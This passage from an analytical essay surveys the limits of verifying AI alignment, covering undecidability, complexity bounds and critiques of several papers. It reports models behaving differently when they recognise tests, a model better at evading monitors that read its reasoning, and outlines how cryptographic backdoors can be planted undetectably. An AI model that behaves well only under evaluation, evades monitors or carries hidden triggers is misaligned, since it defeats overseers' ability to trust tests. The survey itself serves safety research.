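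All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. People usually fear that agents will do better when tested, but this gap also undermines the test as a measurement. If the two sets of cases really match, the bound can also be applied in reverse, so a gap of 37.4 points means that the agents' observations carried at least 0.07 nats of information about the setting. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that the matching is approximate and that six models are too few for firm conclusions.

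The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. Models that correctly guessed that it tested whether they respected warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with only 22.8% for those that thought it tested whether they resisted malicious instructions hidden in the text, perhaps because they mistook a genuine warning for a trick. In a separate experiment, telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose shifted their results substantially in opposite directions. A tester therefore has to consider what the test appears to reward, even if the agent would recognize it as a test anyway.

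An informal experiment from the same month found a large effect in the more familiar direction, with a model behaving better when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Claude models in an environment that tempts agents to take an illegitimate shortcut. When the prompt also said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The added line hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen's. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and this comparison covers only one environment.

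Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so developers have begun to look at internal activity. In Anthropic's audits, an investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal awareness of a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports these figures from Anthropic:

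| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in size or even direction. Without that, a reader can't tell whether the model would behave better or worse in deployment than it did in the audit. The audits also took place under test conditions, so the 43% is not a rate of awareness in ordinary use.

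OpenAI similarly reported in its November system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The newer model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which makes counting how often it says it is being tested a less reliable measure of awareness. In June, the research group Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could tell when they were being evaluated (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

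### Evidence from inside the model

Santos-Grueiro proposes that testers also record the agent's internal states, such as its activations. Two hypotheses that produce the same responses are then distinguishable if, on some histories h, they give internal states s different probabilities:

P(s | h, z, θ_safe) ≠ P(s | h, z, θ_cond)

where θ_safe is an agent that behaves well everywhere and θ_cond one that does so only in tests. He doesn't claim that current tools can provide reliable guarantees.

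This condition is easy to meet, but it is hard to use because two well-behaved networks trained from different random starting points will also have different activations. A difference alone is therefore no sign of misalignment, and the tester has to know which internal differences lead to different behaviour after the test. The relevant part of the network may also be inactive when the tester examines it. For example, the lava agent has no reason to plan its shortcut during a test with guardrails.

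Testers can try to prevent this by changing the agent's internal state. In an experiment from an Anthropic system card, quoted in *igor ivanov s shortform*, researchers suppressed a direction in a model's activations that represented the difference between a test and an ordinary conversation. The model then mentioned tests less often, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose moderately. Suppressing random directions had a much smaller effect, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

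In the theorem's terms, the researchers tried to set z to 0 during a test. For the result to be evidence about deployment, they would have to show that the altered model behaves like the unaltered one in real use. An increase in misbehaviour doesn't show this, because the altered model could still be more careful than the deployed one, or less careful. Comparisons like Hsu and Arnesen's could check it. If suppressing the direction made behaviour in tests match behaviour in production, on cases the researchers hadn't used to find the direction, testers would have reason to trust the method on similar cases.

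Finding no change would be even harder to interpret. Anthropic also suppressed other directions associated with evaluation awareness, with much smaller effects. A tester who had tried only those might have concluded that awareness made little difference. As with a clean audit, the tester would need to know how often the method finds conditional behaviour when it exists. Researchers could measure this on models with planted cues, but for other models they have no complete answer to check against, because no general procedure can determine everything a program will do from its code.

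These methods also require access to the model's internals, which outside auditors rarely have. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

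## Limits from computation

Even an auditor with an agent's complete code and weights may be unable to tell whether the agent is aligned. People who call alignment unverifiable can mean that no algorithm can decide it, that deciding it takes too long, or that a developer can hide a flaw from any inspector with realistic computing power. These claims have separate proofs and different exceptions.

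### No algorithm works for every program

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues treat an agent as a program that turns inputs into outputs. Another program, the judge, approves or rejects each output. The agent is aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. A verifier would be a program that takes any agent's code and always determines correctly whether the agent is aligned.

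No verifier can correctly decide from its code whether every agent is aligned. Suppose one could, and a delivery agent contained a copy of it. At each crossing, the agent runs the verifier on its own code. If the verifier outputs "aligned", the agent takes the wrong route, and if it outputs "misaligned", the agent takes the tester's preferred route, so the verifier is wrong in both cases.

That agent is contrived, but Melo and colleagues also sketch a more general argument from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever finishes on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this for every program. Take any program and input, and build an agent that works like this:

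1. At each crossing, the agent first runs the program on that input and ignores the result.
2. If the program finishes, the agent takes the tester's preferred route.

If the program halts, the agent is right at every crossing. If it doesn't, the agent never moves, which the tester counts as a failure. So anyone with a verifier could solve the halting problem by checking this agent. (If the tester counted an agent that never moves as aligned, the agent in step 2 would take the wrong route instead, and the verdicts would swap.)

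The argument applies beyond deliveries. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that if some programs have a property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

The theorem still allows a verdict on a particular agent. If an agent's whole program is "take the dry route", anyone who reads it can see that the agent will go wrong at crossing B. A verifier can also be right about many programs and answer "don't know" about the rest.

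The theorem also doesn't apply if the agent is a network that does a fixed amount of computation on inputs of L bits. Melo and colleagues point out that a tester could run such a network on all 2ᴸ inputs. With 20 bits, that is about a million runs. But a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so the check would take about 10²³⁶ runs and is possible only in principle.

Rice's theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory. Every real computer has finite memory, so the main obstacle to checking one is time. A program with m bits of memory either stops within 2ᵐ steps or returns to an earlier state and loops forever. A checker can tell which by simulating the program and counting its steps. This takes only about twice the program's memory, but the count may take 2ᵐ steps. Melo and colleagues therefore overstate the memory needed when they argue that checking one computer would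 take a much bigger one, and checking that one would take a bigger one still.

### Agents that are guaranteed to stop

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build alignment into an agent's architecture instead of trying to establish it afterwards. A developer would start from components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. In one design, the judge checks every output of a network, and the system replaces any rejected output with one the judge accepts.

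This system satisfies the judge whatever the network does, so the hard part is writing the judge. For exact alignment, the judge would have to identify the best action under the tester's reward function in every state, and it could then choose actions without the network. The design is more useful for simple prohibitions, such as one against driving down a closed road.

The judge can check an output only if the system produces one. A language model writes until it produces an end marker, which may never happen, so developers cap the length. An agent that calls the model in a loop may still run forever unless developers cap the loop too. Melo and colleagues therefore want every system to reach a final state within a limited number of steps. They acknowledge that this lets an algorithm decide whether a system is aligned but doesn't make it aligned.

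Limiting the number of steps an agent can run makes its alignment checkable in principle only if the limit is fixed in advance. Suppose that on its nth delivery, an agent runs some other program for n steps, then takes the wrong route if that program has finished and the right route otherwise. The agent always chooses a route, but it is aligned only if the other program never finishes, so a method that could verify every agent of this kind would solve the halting problem. With a fixed limit on steps, an agent can read only so much input before it stops, so the number of cases to check is finite.

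### Does self-modification make verification impossible?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes much stronger claims. One is that an algorithm can certify that a system will stay safe only if the system has stopped changing.

Gumbau Mezquita's proof considers an update rule that turns each version of a system into the next. It shows that, for certain update rules, no algorithm can decide for every system whether an update leaves its safety status unchanged, which follows from Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a system *already known to be safe* will still be safe after the update, but this conclusion doesn't follow.

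The paper's own example is a counterexample. It calls a program "safe" if it answers every input, and the update removes the program's answers to all inputs except 0. This makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts this is always right. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it was safe before the update. Some systems that never stop changing can also be certified. If every update adds 1 to a program's outputs, each version computes a different function, but a program that answers every input will still do so after each update.

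The conclusion does hold for a system that can replace itself with any program it writes, because checking its next version then means checking an arbitrary program. This is a good reason to restrict which updates an agent can make, and Gumbau Mezquita lists such restrictions among the ways to contain a system.

Gumbau Mezquita also rejects Melo and colleagues' proposed solution, citing Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita infers that nobody can certify safety across all finite environments. But the theorem is about arbitrary statements, and a tester usually checks one particular standard. The two-environment test, for example, certifies approximate alignment in infinitely many environments that share the same states.

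Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can check any single finite environment, but argues that if P ≠ PSPACE, this takes exponential time in the worst case. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and PSPACE those it can solve with polynomial memory. The assumption would rule out a polynomial-time method for the hardest problems in PSPACE, but not running times between polynomial and exponential, such as 2^√n.

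Another of the paper's theorems is that a verifier who looks at finitely many outputs can always miss a fault elsewhere. This holds when the verifier only observes behaviour and assumes nothing about the agent. But someone who reads the program "take the dry route" knows its output for infinitely many inputs without testing any.

### Problems that are decidable but too slow

For neural networks with fixed inputs, the difficulty is the time needed to check them. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A ReLU network is built from units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. The earlier rule that a robot facing an obstacle must never choose "forward" is an example of a simple property.

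A problem is in NP if someone can quickly check a proposed solution. Here, a solution is a sensor reading that breaks the rule, and running the network once is enough to check it. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, and no known method solves every case of such a problem in polynomial time.

The exponential growth comes from the number of possible on-off patterns among the network's units. If the tester knew which units were passing their input through, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and linear programming could find a violation quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, too many to check one by one. Practical tools rule out many patterns at once, and researchers compare these tools at an annual competition.

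Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can be far harder to check. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study *unique-hard-attention* transformers, a simplified class in which each attention step copies information from exactly one position in the text. Each transformer reads a string and accepts or rejects it. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one string is EXPSPACE-complete, and that deciding whether two of them accept the same strings is equally hard. If accepting a string stands for taking a forbidden action, the first problem is deciding whether any input triggers that action.

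EXPSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with memory exponential in the size of the input. Its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time solution, whereas for NP-complete problems this is widely believed but not proven.

The proof depends on how compactly a transformer can describe very long strings. One of the paper's examples accepts only strings that count through every 4-bit number, with a letter after each:

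0000a#0001b#0010c#…

The transformer checks the count by attending from each # to the previous one and comparing the two numbers. The shortest string it accepts has 16 blocks of 6 symbols, or 96 symbols. Each extra bit more than doubles that length but adds little to the transformer.

Bergsträßer and colleagues then arrange such counts in rows and have the transformer compare each block with the same-numbered block in the previous row, which lets it check the full record of a long computation. The resulting transformers grow only polynomially in size with n, but their shortest accepted string has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols. For n = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸ symbols, and a tester would see every shorter string rejected.

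The result assumes that inputs can be of any length. Real models have a maximum length, and when that maximum is counted as part of the problem's size, the problem is in NP again, because one run of the model confirms a bad input. Some restricted kinds of attention are also easier to check. If every step attends only to earlier positions and ties go to the first position, the problem is in NEXP, a class inside EXPSPACE, though it may still take exponential time or more. The problem remains as hard as before if ties go to the last position instead.

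These are also worst-case results. They show that some networks are hard to check, but those networks may be nothing like the ones training produces. Großmann makes the same point about restricted systems. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot encode such large counters.

### Flaws that an inspector cannot find

A developer might also deliberately make a network hard to check. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows how a malicious trainer can use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any model. Anyone can check a digital signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. In outline, the altered model gives the output the attacker wants if its input contains a valid signature, and otherwise behaves like the original. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find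 an input on which the two models differ.

A delivery agent is misaligned even if it takes the wrong route only when a parcel's label carries a valid signature, because the definition of alignment covers every state. If only one of the 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit codes is valid, a random label has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of exposing the agent. With unlimited time, a tester could expose it by trying every label, but could not expose an agent that behaves like an aligned one throughout the test.

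This guarantee doesn't cover a tester who can read the code and might notice the signature check. For that case, Goldwasser and colleagues prove a narrower result about certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features. The trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data, and plants the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspector can detect the backdoor, even with the architecture, weights and training data. An auditor who supplied the random numbers would prevent this particular attack.

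An attacker who can only contribute training data has less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers a trigger rule that reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. If training can install the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples could recover it by repeating the training. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn.

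Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret key was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when the key was designed to be hard to learn. But the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor, and an auditor who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor won't have them.

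### Checking "The Alignment Trap"

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) uses computational hardness, hidden triggers and other arguments to claim that safe, highly capable AI is impossible. Several of the proofs don't support this claim.

Yao proves that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. The problem is the complement of the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a bad input exists. The result is sound for policies that can encode any logical formula. The abstract extends it to "non-zero error tolerances", but the proof covers only tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ for inputs of m bits. Such a tolerance is smaller than the share of a single input, so even one mistake exceeds it.

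Yao then argues that a realistic requirement, such as one error per billion, falls in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. By the formula, this is true only if inputs have at most 29 bits, which allows at most about 537 million inputs, and a computer can check them all. For longer inputs the proof doesn't apply, and random testing becomes an option. An agent that errs on at least one in a billion inputs has at most a 5% chance of passing three billion random tests. This number of tests is large, but it doesn't grow with the length of the input.

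Another theorem is that robustly safe networks have measure zero, so a network with randomly chosen weights would almost never be safe. The proof assumes that a tiny change to the weights can always make a safe network unsafe. But if a network is safe by some margin, a small enough change leaves it safe. In the delivery example, an agent with weights (−1, −5) stays aligned if its puddle weight changes by less than 2. In Yao's own simulation of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) met a 1% error limit. If the safe set had measure zero, the expected number would be zero.

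Yao builds a policy with a secret trigger to show that no alignment technique can make verification easy, but the trigger is much weaker than the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues. The policy causes a catastrophe whenever the first bit of a pseudorandom function is 1, which happens for about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss it only about once in 1,000 times. A rarer trigger would fix that problem. Yao also claims that nobody can neutralise the trigger without breaking the cryptography, but a filter that replaces every catastrophic output with a safe one neutralises it without needing the key.

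Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that a capable AI will search for the situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a reason to care about rare errors, but the worst case in a complexity proof is a network that is hard to verify, not a situation in which safeguards fail. An agent's skill at finding dangerous situations doesn't make its own network hard to verify.

### How much tester and agent must communicate

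Computing power isn't the only cost. Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how many bits agents with different information must exchange to agree approximately. For N agents and M tasks, the worst case requires a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

M · N² · log(1/ε)

where ε is how far apart their answers may be. In the proof, two agents who must agree to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ need at least log₂((1 − δ)/ε) bits for each task. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 6.6, so they need at least seven.

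For two agents and 1,000 tasks, the bound is 7,000 bits, which is less than a kilobyte. It becomes prohibitive only if the number of tasks or agents is enormous. The proof also uses separate tasks, so agreement on one doesn't help with the next. The delivery agent's crossings are related, because the same two weights determine the right answer at all of them. A tester also needs only a pass or a fail, not full agreement.

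### Why the small tests are still possible

The exact tests of Brown and colleagues don't contradict any of these results, because they apply only to a restricted set of agents and problems:

| Restriction | What it allows | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states and actions, with known transitions | The tester can solve their own planning problem and list every inequality | Inputs can be unlimited, and no algorithm may be able to decide alignment |
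| Rewards are weighted sums of known features | A few numbers determine the right action everywhere | Every state may need its own question |
| The agent is rational | Its reward determines what it does in states nobody asked about | A network can contain exceptions that take exponential time to find |
| The agent answers truthfully | The tester can check the reported weights without inspecting the network | An agent with a backdoor can report perfect weights |

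The two-environment test does not require known features, but the tester must ask the agent about every state and control what the actions do.

A finite set of states can still be very large. If each of 20 roads can be open or closed, the map has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible conditions, and the total number of states is that number multiplied by the number of positions the delivery agent can be in. The exact test may have only two questions, but the tester has to solve a planning problem over all those states to find them. With 100 such roads, there would be too many states to list.

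Brown and colleagues assume that the agent is rational, meaning that it always acts optimally. To do this, the agent must have solved its own planning problem, which takes further computation. If the agent is a trained network, the tester would have to check that its actions always follow from its reported reward weights. This can be as hard as checking any other property of a network, and a trainer may have hidden the exceptions. If the agent instead consists of an explicit list of reward weights and a planning program with a proof of correctness, the tester can read the weights and rely on the proof.
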